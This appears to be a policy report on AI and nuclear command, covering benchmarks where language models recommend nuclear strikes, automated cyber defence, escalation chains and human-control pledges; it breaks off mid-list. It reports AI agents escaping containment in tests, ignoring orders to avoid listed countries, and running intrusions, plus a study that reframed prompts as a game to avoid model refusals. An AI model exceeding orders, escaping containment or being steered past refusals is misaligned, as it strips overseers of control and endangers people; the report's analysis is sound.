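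*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely recommend nuclear use. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, gave 151 short scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

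Claude never recommended nuclear use in these answers, and every other model did so in under 2 percent of them. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, or about one answer in fifty, which is still a lot for such a decision. But it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58 percent.

The third study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found the highest rates. It gave nine models a single decision in a board game between two fictional nations. Each model advised the only nation with nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game immediately with no possibility of retaliation. In one version, the model's side was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent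 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests using the same model:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2's results |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
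| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Reached that level in every game |
| Touchent, already winning | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 100% of English runs |

The rows measure different things, and a long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question. But that cannot explain Touchent's result, because each run in that study also involved only one decision. How often GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear weapons depends on the test.

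### Why the results vary so much

Some of the variation comes from wording. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and that some advisers wanted a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

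The country the model advised mattered more. Averaged across models, the share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The difference could come from a prejudice in the models or a reasonable reading of each country's known policy, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

The language a model reasons in can matter even more. In runs where Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched 93 percent of the time when Touchent's English prompt told it to reason in English, and 37 percent of the time when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Most of the other models launched so often that language made little difference.

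Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent of prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear ones. For DeepSeek that figure was 42 percent, so two officers asking it the same question could easily get very different advice. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation between answers. A military could reduce this randomness to make the advice more repeatable, but that would not improve its quality.

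The available actions and the rules for winning also shape the results. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won outright. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model could therefore win by destroying the enemy's cities. Touchent designed a game in which launching was always the best move. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no score to maximise, but only one of the five options was restraint. When they reran a small sample with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled one of the original options, often with conditions attached.

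None of the models could suffer the consequences of its choices. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore come from a game that avoided those refusals. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Those models still escalated, though nobody knows whether the instruction affected them. Wargames with human players have the same weakness, since the players don't face real consequences either.

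A deeper explanation is that models learn from text, and much of the writing about nuclear crises concerns escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations have studied how states escalate more than how they de-escalate, and that models may have learned this emphasis. Payne notes that Cold War strategists often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Neither study tested the idea, which would require training models on different texts. Touchent's language experiment offers indirect support. Claude Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often included moral considerations, although the prompt contained none, and Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims.

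A model's behaviour depends on its later training as well as the text it first learned from. GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 probably learned from much the same text, but only GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in the simulations.

### No test of an attack on the model's own warning system

None of the scenarios described in these studies involves a cyberattack that feeds a model false data from its own sensors or cuts it off from its own forces. In their main account, Rivera and colleagues describe a cyberattack by one nation on another but don't mention nuclear warning or command. The seven crises in Payne's game concern alliances, resources, territory, shifts in power, the survival of a government and fear of a first strike. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. Their other scenarios may include an attack on command systems,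 since they drew on research about cyber threats to NC3, but their main results combine all 76 scenarios.

In all of these tests, the model can take the description of the crisis as given, which is a serious gap for anyone considering AI-assisted responses to cyberattacks. After a cyberattack on a warning system, the attacker might have altered that description. A useful test would give a model conflicting reports from satellites and radars, tell it that someone had recently broken into the network, and see whether it asked for more evidence or recommended a response.

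Payne's "first strike" scenario comes closest. Both sides learn from their intelligence services that the other is preparing a massive nuclear attack, and are told in their instructions that they must strike first to survive. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. In another game, Claude pointed out that confidence in its intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and began by pulling its forces back, though it later escalated and won. Two games are too few to show how often either model would respond this way.

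### How experienced players treated a rival's AI

In a game that CSIS ran in 2023, an enemy attacked early-warning systems, but it used conventional weapons and the players were human. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 people who each had at least ten years of national-security experience. They advised a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. Both knew that the rival used AI, but only one had an estimate of how advanced that AI was.

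The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players chose from 24 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions and military moves. In the second, the rival struck the ally's bases, killing four of the players' military advisers. In the third, it attacked the players' intelligence satellites, major early-warning radars, airfields and ports. The rival's moves were scripted and did not depend on what the players did.

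Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference. They chose similar mixes of diplomacy and pressure in the first round, and later gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception was their response to the large attack in the third round. Players who knew the extent of the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while players who didn't know it chose a stronger conventional response. Some of the second group argued for escalating sharply to end the fighting.

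By contrast, the British politicians in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment became more cautious when a machine controlled the Russian weapons. They knew exactly what would trigger the machine, whereas the players were guessing. The two results are compatible if people become more cautious when they understand an opponent's automation and more forceful when they do not. If so, a state that adopts AI in its command system without disclosing how it works may provoke the attacks it fears.

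Some players also worried that if they cut the rival's communications, its AI would give advice based on outdated information. CSIS adds that blinding a rival could set off a "dead hand" system.

The CSIS games are too small to support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With 29 players, only a large effect would have been statistically significant. Players also discussed their options with others in the same room, so their choices were not fully independent. Most importantly, in every group the rival had AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI and cannot show what difference the AI itself made. CSIS acknowledges the small number of players and the need to test more levels of AI capability.

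### Escalation and the design of the tests

Two results support the view that language models are prone to escalate. Researchers found at least some escalation in models from several companies, in tests with quite different designs. The models Payne tested never made even a symbolic concession, although they had eight kinds of concession to choose from.

The opposing view is that the design of the tests causes the escalation. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and Touchent made launching the winning move. The only deliberate choice of all-out war in Payne's games came in a scenario whose instructions called for a nuclear first strike. People escalate in wargames too. Some teams in Schneider and colleagues' 580-player wargame used nuclear weapons. None of the 2026 studies gave its scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more restrained.

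The second view is right that no single test result predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis, since GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use ranges from under 2 percent to 100 percent depending on the test. But this does not justify using models as advisers. If a model's advice depends so much on the rules, deadlines and assumptions in its prompt, it also depends on who writes the prompt and what data go into it. Much like Payne's harshest scenarios, a false missile warning would present the model with a deadline, a threat to national survival and intelligence that the enemy is about to strike, so an attacker who could plant one might be able to change the model's advice without tampering with the model.

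The evidence therefore does not support asking a language model whether to use or threaten nuclear weapons during a crisis, or letting its answer help trigger a preset response. None of these studies tested narrower tasks, such as summarising reports, so they provide little evidence about those uses. They also did not measure whether a model's advice changes people's decisions, which Jensen and colleagues list as a subject for future research.

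Models could be more useful in peacetime planning, when nobody has to act on their answers. Planners could run one scenario hundreds of times with small changes to find which assumptions change the recommendation from talks to a strike, then examine those assumptions for themselves. They should not treat agreement between runs as a sign of good advice. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

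Results for a publicly available model may not apply to a military system built on it, because the military would add its own instructions, documents and software tools. As Jensen and colleagues advise, the military would have to test the finished system separately. For a system meant to help respond to cyberattacks on nuclear command, those tests would have to include scenarios in which some of the system's information is false.

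## Defending one's own networks and striking back outside them

A military that finds an intruder in its warning or command network has many possible responses besides nuclear weapons. It could disconnect a single computer, or it could bomb the building from which the attack seems to have come. The table orders the main options roughly by how far they reach beyond the military's own equipment. (In a protected mode, a system keeps working but refuses outside connections and changes to its software.)

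| Response | How fast it must be | Cost of a mistake | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Seconds or minutes, if malicious code is spreading | Loss of whatever the machine does | Usually, by reconnecting it |
| Switch to a backup | Seconds for warning data, longer elsewhere | Brief disruption | Yes, if the original system still works |
| Move to a protected mode | Minutes | Slower work and some blocked messages | Yes |
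| Raise the alert level | Minutes for bombers, hours for most other forces | Tired crews and an alarmed adversary | Forces can stand down, but the adversary may already have reacted |
| Disrupt the attacker's computers | Rarely urgent if the defender can block the attack | Damage to an innocent owner, or a wider conflict | Sometimes, since many effects are temporary |
| Strike with conventional weapons | Hours or days | Deaths, and possibly war with the wrong country | No |
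| Use nuclear weapons | Minutes if missiles are in flight; otherwise it can wait while the weapons and someone to order their use survive | Possibly millions of deaths | No |

The responses that need speed are usually also the ones that do the least harm if they are mistaken. Isolating a machine an hour late may achieve nothing, because the malicious code could have spread by then, whereas a retaliatory air strike can usually wait a week. Missiles in flight set a deadline for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack alone does not.

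Raising the alert level is harder to classify as defense or retaliation. A state does it on its own territory and can call it off by radio, but an adversary watching by satellite can see bombers leave their bases without knowing why.

### Advance authority for defence

Feaver and Geers studied nuclear pre-delegation partly to learn whether the people who defend computer networks should have similar authority to act without asking. They find three similarities in favour: nuclear attacks and cyberattacks can both be very fast, take unforeseen forms, and involve technology that few political leaders understand. If every response to a cyberattack needed approval from the top, the damage would often be done before leaders had worked out what was happening. Even a commander with advance authority might be too slow, so they expect some automation to be inevitable.

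Authorizing responses in advance is harder to justify for cyberattacks than for nuclear attacks. Missiles have "a return address", while the source of a cyberattack is often unclear until after a full investigation. Cyberattacks are also far less destructive than nuclear war, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving up control.

They conclude that advance authority suits defence better than counterattack. To stop malicious code, an operator has to find, isolate and neutralise it, but does not need to know who sent it or why. They add that formal pre-delegation may not be necessary for defence, because system administrators already have the authority to protect their own networks.

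In 2008, the US military discovered malicious code on the networks of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps Russian, but could not precisely identify the culprit. The Pentagon still took the large defensive step of banning removable flash drives across its forces worldwide. The ban was just as useful whether or not Russia was responsible, but retaliating against Russia would have been a serious mistake if it was not.

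Defensive actions can be taken without knowing who attacked, but that alone does not justify authorising them in advance. An operator could shut down an entire command network without identifying the attacker, and that might be a terrible decision. Advance authority suits a defensive action only if taking it by mistake would also do little harm and could be reversed. Most defensive actions meet this condition, but some would interrupt machines whose work a country cannot lose for even ten minutes.

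### How fast attackers and defenders now work

In 2017, Feaver and Geers wrote that malicious code crosses a network at close to the speed of light, but that a whole cyberattack usually moved at human speed, in many steps, and that defenders could catch it at any of them. AI has since sped up several of those steps.

At the end of August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, four days after the flaws became public. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by an investment firm, reports that the agents went from an empty workspace to their first real victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the central administrator account at only 12 of the organisations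 GreyNoise identified, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt, as Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out.

Other reports describe the same trend. The Zero Day Clock dashboard estimates that the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. The dashboard's prediction of one minute for 2027 is an extrapolation. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* is a researcher's account of using an AI system to turn a newly published repair into a working attack in 51 minutes. A person had to help once when the AI got stuck, but an expert working without AI would have needed at least two days. Attackers may not have to wait for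 a repair. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned.

Even so, most flaws never lead to an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but that Google's researchers saw attackers use only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed that year. They counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. Attackers now exploit the flaws they choose much faster, but the number they exploit has grown more slowly.

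This evidence does not directly measure the danger to a nuclear command network. The PaperCut agents attacked commercial software that anyone could reach over the internet, while much of NC3 is old, specialised and separate from the internet. Google also counts only observed attacks, and a state that broke into a military network would try hard to avoid being observed. The commercial evidence probably applies best to the systems around NC3. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems, finds that armed forces now depend on commercial cloud services, satellites and undersea cables that they do not control.

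AI speeds up defence too, but unevenly. In October 2026, a single researcher using AI took one week to find serious flaws that had gone unnoticed for more than ten years in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities From Months* compares this with months of work for a specialised team. Installing repairs is much slower. The same article cites industry reports in which the median time to finish installing them rose from 32 to 43 days, while the time attackers needed to exploit a flaw fell to about seven days by 2025.

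Slow response can delay defenders far more than slow detection, as it did in an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September. AI agents carried out the later stages of the intrusion by themselves. According to Symantec's analysis, reported in Infosecurity Magazine, the defenders detected the attack after 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later, and took another nine hours to contain it. Permission to isolate the affected machines automatically might have saved most of a day.

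The Dutch case is good evidence for preset containment. SC Media's columnist wants security and IT staff to be authorized in advance to restrict access to a vulnerable program, or switch off one of its features, while a permanent repair is tested. Both measures are easy to reverse. But the Dutch case does not support an automatic counterattack, because the institute's problem was an intruder still inside its network.

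The US military was still working on AI to defend NC3 in June 2026, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks. In March, U.S. Strategic Command had gathered government specialists for an NC3 Cyber Summit on AI and other new technologies (U.S. Strategic Command, 2026). A Space Force colonel quoted by TWZ suggested that data on cybersecurity trends and adversaries' activities could help decision-makers. It is not publicly known whether any of this software may isolate a machine by itself or can only alert an operator, a difference that could be very important in an early-warning system.

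### When isolation blinds a warning system

There seems to be no public record of a defensive program cutting off a nuclear warning system, so this example is hypothetical. Software at a centre that processes early-warning data correctly identifies malicious code on a server and isolates the server within two seconds. That server combines readings from the infrared satellites into the picture that warning crews see, and its backup is down for maintenance, so the crews have no satellite warning for twenty minutes. If an enemy launched missiles at the start of that period, the crews would learn of them only from the ground radars, ten minutes or more after the launch.

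The country lost its earliest warning even though the response needed no attribution and the software made no error in detection. An attacker who knew the rule but lacked the skill to disable the server could get the defensive software to do it by planting something harmless that looked dangerous.

The software could avoid the problem only if someone had recorded what the server did and what could replace it. That may be difficult, since Feaver and Geers remark that many organisations lack a good map of their own networks.

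Isolation could also set off the military's other preset responses. Suppose the country's own software cuts off the satellite feed, and the air force has a standing order to launch its flying command posts when that feed fails. The crews take off, and officers elsewhere, who know only that the feed has failed and the command posts are in the air, conclude that an attack has begun.

An adversary might be just as confused. If the defensive software isolated dozens of machines at once and moved the network to a protected mode, an adversary monitoring it for signs of an attack would suddenly stop picking up signals, then see command aircraft taking off. A state about to launch a first strike would probably take the same steps to protect itself from retaliation. The adversary would most likely wait for an explanation in a calm period, but might not in a crisis.

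The obvious remedy is to have the software start the backup and check that it works before isolating anything. If no backup works, the software could block the server's outside connections, leave the satellite data flowing, mark the data as suspect and call an operator. Designers could also limit how many machines the software may isolate at once and, for each type of sensor, make at least one data route to the crews off limits to it.

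These precautions give the malicious code more time to spread, and a backup that runs the same software may already contain it. Worse, an intruder on the server might be able to make it report missiles that don't exist or hide real ones. Crews would then have to choose between no satellite data and data they cannot trust. Neither is safe, but having no satellite data may be better if the crews know why it is missing and radar reports reach them by a separate route. If all their data passes through the same server, there is no good automatic rule, and the centre needs a second route for data more than faster software.

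Feaver and Geers's reasoning holds for the great majority of machines in a command network, such as office computers, maintenance systems and duplicate servers. But automatically isolating a machine with no substitute can do as much harm as the attack.

### Striking back

Feaver and Geers leave some room for counterattack. If a serious attack comes from a foreign network, they would first ask that country's police and network administrators to help stop it. If the country refuses, or there is no time to ask, they suggest a series of steps:

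1. Discard the malicious traffic somewhere on the internet before it reaches its target.
2. Break into the attacking computer and end only the malicious program, leaving the others running.
3. Shut the whole computer down.
4. In extreme cases, destroy it physically.

They would permit damage to an adversary's data or computers only when nothing else could stop a grievous attack. Defenders could act against the computer sending the attack without knowing who controlled it, but they would have to positively identify the attacker before any significant retaliation. They also suggest telling the attacking computer's administrator and the national police what the military is doing and why.

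Even the second step can go badly wrong. Attackers often work through other people's computers, and Feaver and Geers warn that such a machine might also serve a hospital or another country's essential services. In a conflict between nuclear powers, it might be part of the adversary's command network. Disrupting it would then be a cyberattack on NC3, with all the dangers of the original attack. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, distinguishes disrupting a system's function from destroying it, and deliberate acts from accidental or unauthorised ones. These distinctions are useful to investigators, but officers whose screens went blank could not tell in the first few minutes whether the system had been disrupted or destroyed, or whether the act was deliberate.

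Speed is also less useful in striking back. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director whom Feaver and Geers cite, said in 2010 that a president can order the bombing of a factory at any time, while a sophisticated cyberattack takes months or years of preparation. To have an instant counterattack ready, a state would usually need to break into the adversary's networks in peacetime and stay there, which the adversary could interpret as preparation for war. AI has weakened Hayden's point by shortening the preparation, at least for attacks on common commercial software, but it has not made it much easier to know whose computer a counterattack would hit.

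Some attacks cannot be blocked from inside the network, for instance when an adversary floods a communications link from thousands of machines. That is a fair reason to prepare a counterattack, but a weaker one for making it automatic. Filtering the traffic upstream deals with many of these floods, and commanders who have a backup link can take an hour to decide whether to strike back against the rest.

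*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the question of what would happen if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions. According to CNAS, four leading AI companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Ezra and Zhang report that the PaperCut agents ignored orders to avoid 28 listed countries.

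In September 2026, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed ways to address this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its orders or be taken over by an intruder, and the victim might not be able to tell this from a deliberate attack. In a response to Sisson's earlier article, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further and suggests that the United States and China pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all.

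Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, and either promise would be hard to verify. Kahl notes that offensive AI software can sit on civilian as well as military networks, and that an outsider can hardly tell which military systems contain AI. But the case for Kahl's pledge does not depend entirely on verification, because a state that fears a mistaken war has reason to keep automatic counterattacks away from a rival's nuclear network, whatever the rival does.

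### How automated responses can feed each other

Jiang worries mainly that two automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might read that response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. This could happen even if neither side wanted a conflict and neither system malfunctioned. Sisson adds that each time a state uses an AI-enabled system to respond to a crisis, it creates another opportunity for a failure or a provocation.

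The flash crash of 6 May 2010 offers a limited comparison from financial markets. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost a thousand points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. American regulators later traced much of the fall to a program that was selling a very large number of futures contracts, which are bets on future share prices. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which made trading heavier still, so the first program sold more. The fall in futures ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

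Each program did roughly what its designers intended, but together they caused a crash that nobody had planned. The crash looked enough like sabotage that American officials considered whether a cyberattack was responsible. Feaver and Geers note that the officials found no evidence of one.

The comparison has two limits. The trading programs reacted to the same prices many times a second, whereas militaries observe each other slowly and imperfectly, so people have more room to step in. But nobody has the power to pause two rival militaries, while the exchange could halt every trader at once and officials could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards.

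A chain between two states might run as follows. State A's software mistakes a fault for an intrusion and cuts off a group of networks, including one that State B was quietly monitoring. Four further steps could follow:

1. State B's software treats the sudden loss of access as preparation for an attack and disrupts some of State A's military computers.
2. State A moves its command network to a protected mode and puts its bombers on alert.
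3. State B detects the bombers and sends its mobile missiles out of their bases.
4. State A detects the missiles leaving and prepares its own for launch.

Suppose that each response has a 0.8 probability of provoking the next. The chance that all four steps follow is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If people review each response before it happens and halt half of them, the probability at each step drops to 0.4, and the chance of reaching the fourth step is under 3 percent. The benefit is large because it multiplies at every step. It also depends on who does the reviewing:

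| Review | Calculation | Chance that all four steps follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8⁴ | 41% |
| Both states halt half of their responses | 0.4⁴ | 2.6% |
| Only one state does so | 0.4² × 0.8² | 10% |
| Both review, but nobody halts anything after the first step | 0.4 × 0.8³ | 20% |

A state can therefore reduce the danger a good deal by itself, even if its rival automates everything. The last row is less encouraging because, once the first response has gone ahead, later reviewers may assume that a real attack is under way, especially if they all see the same mistaken report. If they do, their approval adds little protection against error.

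The figure of 0.8 is invented, and states have usually reacted to cyberattacks with restraint, so a realistic probability for human decision-makers may be much lower. At 0.3, the chance of all four steps is below 1 percent even without review. But a preset response follows whenever its trigger occurs, so the probability at each step depends on whether the other side's last move meets the trigger. Two militaries that write their rules in secret cannot calculate this probability in advance.

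Review also has drawbacks, since people who halt half of all responses will stop some that were justified. Delaying a justified counterattack or missile alert by an hour may do little harm, but waiting for a reviewer while a machine spreads malicious code could mean losing the network. Review is most valuable for actions that the other side can see or feel, and these seldom have to happen within seconds.

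Escalation could also be interrupted by a military hotline, which Jiang proposes so that one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The United States and Russia set up a similar line for cyber incidents in 2013, between a White House official and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the existing US-China military line would help much. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she expects nobody in the Chinese system to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which could take days. Software could complete all four steps long before then. A hotline would be useful only if each side's rules delayed any action against the other until someone had tried to call,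 and allowed for the call going unanswered.

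## What human control would have to mean

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are a sentence or less, and they differ in what people are supposed to control. Some cover only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover carrying out the decision or the evidence behind it. The same preset response could therefore break one government's promise but not another's.

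### The promises as written

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made its broadest promise of human control, to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons (quoted in Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). Britain and France adopted similar wording in a joint paper with the United States that year. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise to the warning data a president sees.

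Congress chose narrower language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. It declared that the use of AI must not weaken the existing principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". That principle does not cover the evidence behind the decision. The section is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

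On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), China returned to an older formula, human control over "relevant weapon systems", in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. That wording is less specific because it could include nuclear weapons but does not name them.

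Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", saying the technology was not yet well enough understood. Better software could change that judgement.

India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan endorsed a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that includes human control in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found no clear position from Israel or North Korea.

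The UN General Assembly asked for more than any of these governments had promised. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, with or without AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

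The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico, which introduced it, told the committee that the resolution created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

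Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution although its principle was close to their own. They said the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. That is a fair description, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and reducing nuclear risk. Mennesson and Harjani also suspect that nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. Russia objected that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

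Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the phrase "human control" because their officials fear it makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons sound legitimate. Su and colleagues report that this objection led the United States to leave the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

### What stands in December 2026

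Diplomacy in 2026 added little to these promises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In June, UN members held their first UN-sponsored meeting on military AI, an informal exchange (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

In November a conference on conventional weapons agreed to hold further talks on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). These talks don't cover nuclear command, but governments have argued about what human control means longer there than anywhere else.

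The latest appeal came from a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. ETV Bharat's Telugu-language article *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported on 5 December that the 75 participating members called for full human control of nuclear weapons and that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

The United States could keep, narrow or drop its 2022 promise in its review of its guidance on nuclear employment. Saalman noted in February 2026 that the Trump administration had published no nuclear posture review in 2025, which left the 2022 sentence as the latest official wording of its kind. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could define "human control", but that agreement does not restrict any system.

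STRATCOM is using more AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). STRATCOM does many things besides nuclear warning, so the remark does not show that AI helps to judge missile attacks. But the commander was describing the interpretation of large streams of data, the kind of work that informs a president's decision.

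### Three cases that test the wording

Three hypothetical cases show how much these promises would allow.

In the first case, a president approves a launch rule in peacetime. Four years later, software finds that the rule's conditions have been met and launches the missiles, with no further human decision.

In the second, software reports an attack and an officer has 30 seconds to confirm the finding before it goes to the president as a verified warning. Such a deadline is realistic. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds during the May 2025 conflict to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

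In the third, an AI system sorts data from hundreds of sensors and passes on the small part it classifies as relevant. People make every decision, but they never see the rest of the data.

| Promise | Software launches under an old rule | Officer confirms in 30 seconds | AI filters the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (Britain and France similar) | Forbidden, since nobody approves the launch at the time | Allowed | Covered if filtering counts as "critical" |
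| US law, section 1638 | Probably contrary to policy | Not covered | Not covered |
| United States and China, 2024 (India similar) | Unclear, since a person did decide, but years earlier | Allowed | Not covered |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Forbidden on a natural reading | Allowed, unless "oversight" requires more than a confirmation | Covered |

Supporters of an American dead hand could argue that their system satisfies the 2024 statement, because the president makes the decision and the machine only carries it out. The statement does not specify when the person must decide. The 2022 American wording is harder to satisfy because it also requires a person in the loop for execution, but it would still allow Eisenhower's arrangement, in which commanders carried out instructions received years before.

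None of the promises clearly rules out giving the officer only 30 seconds to decide. This is a large gap because people with little time and no easy way to check a machine may simply approve what it reports. The 2022 wording may cover the AI filter, but the government that built the filter would decide whether its work was "critical". That government could also say that a human was in the loop because officers read the filter's output.

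The term "AI" creates another gap. In the context of NC3, Mennesson and Harjani use it for systems trained on large datasets, not for software that follows programmed rules. By that definition, Perimeter, as publicly described, contains no AI. A government could promise never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon and still keep a fixed-rule machine that can launch one. The 2022 American sentence and the UN's main demand avoid this problem because they apply to any kind of software.

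### Five conditions that someone could check

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what meaningful control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or if AI had left them too little time to do without it. One answer is to replace the general promise with conditions that an inspector with access to the system could test:

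1. The person has more time to decide than the necessary checks take.
2. The person can consult at least one source of evidence that has not passed through the software.
3. If the person refuses or does nothing, the action does not happen.
4. Someone can stop the action until a stated moment, using a channel separate from the network under attack.
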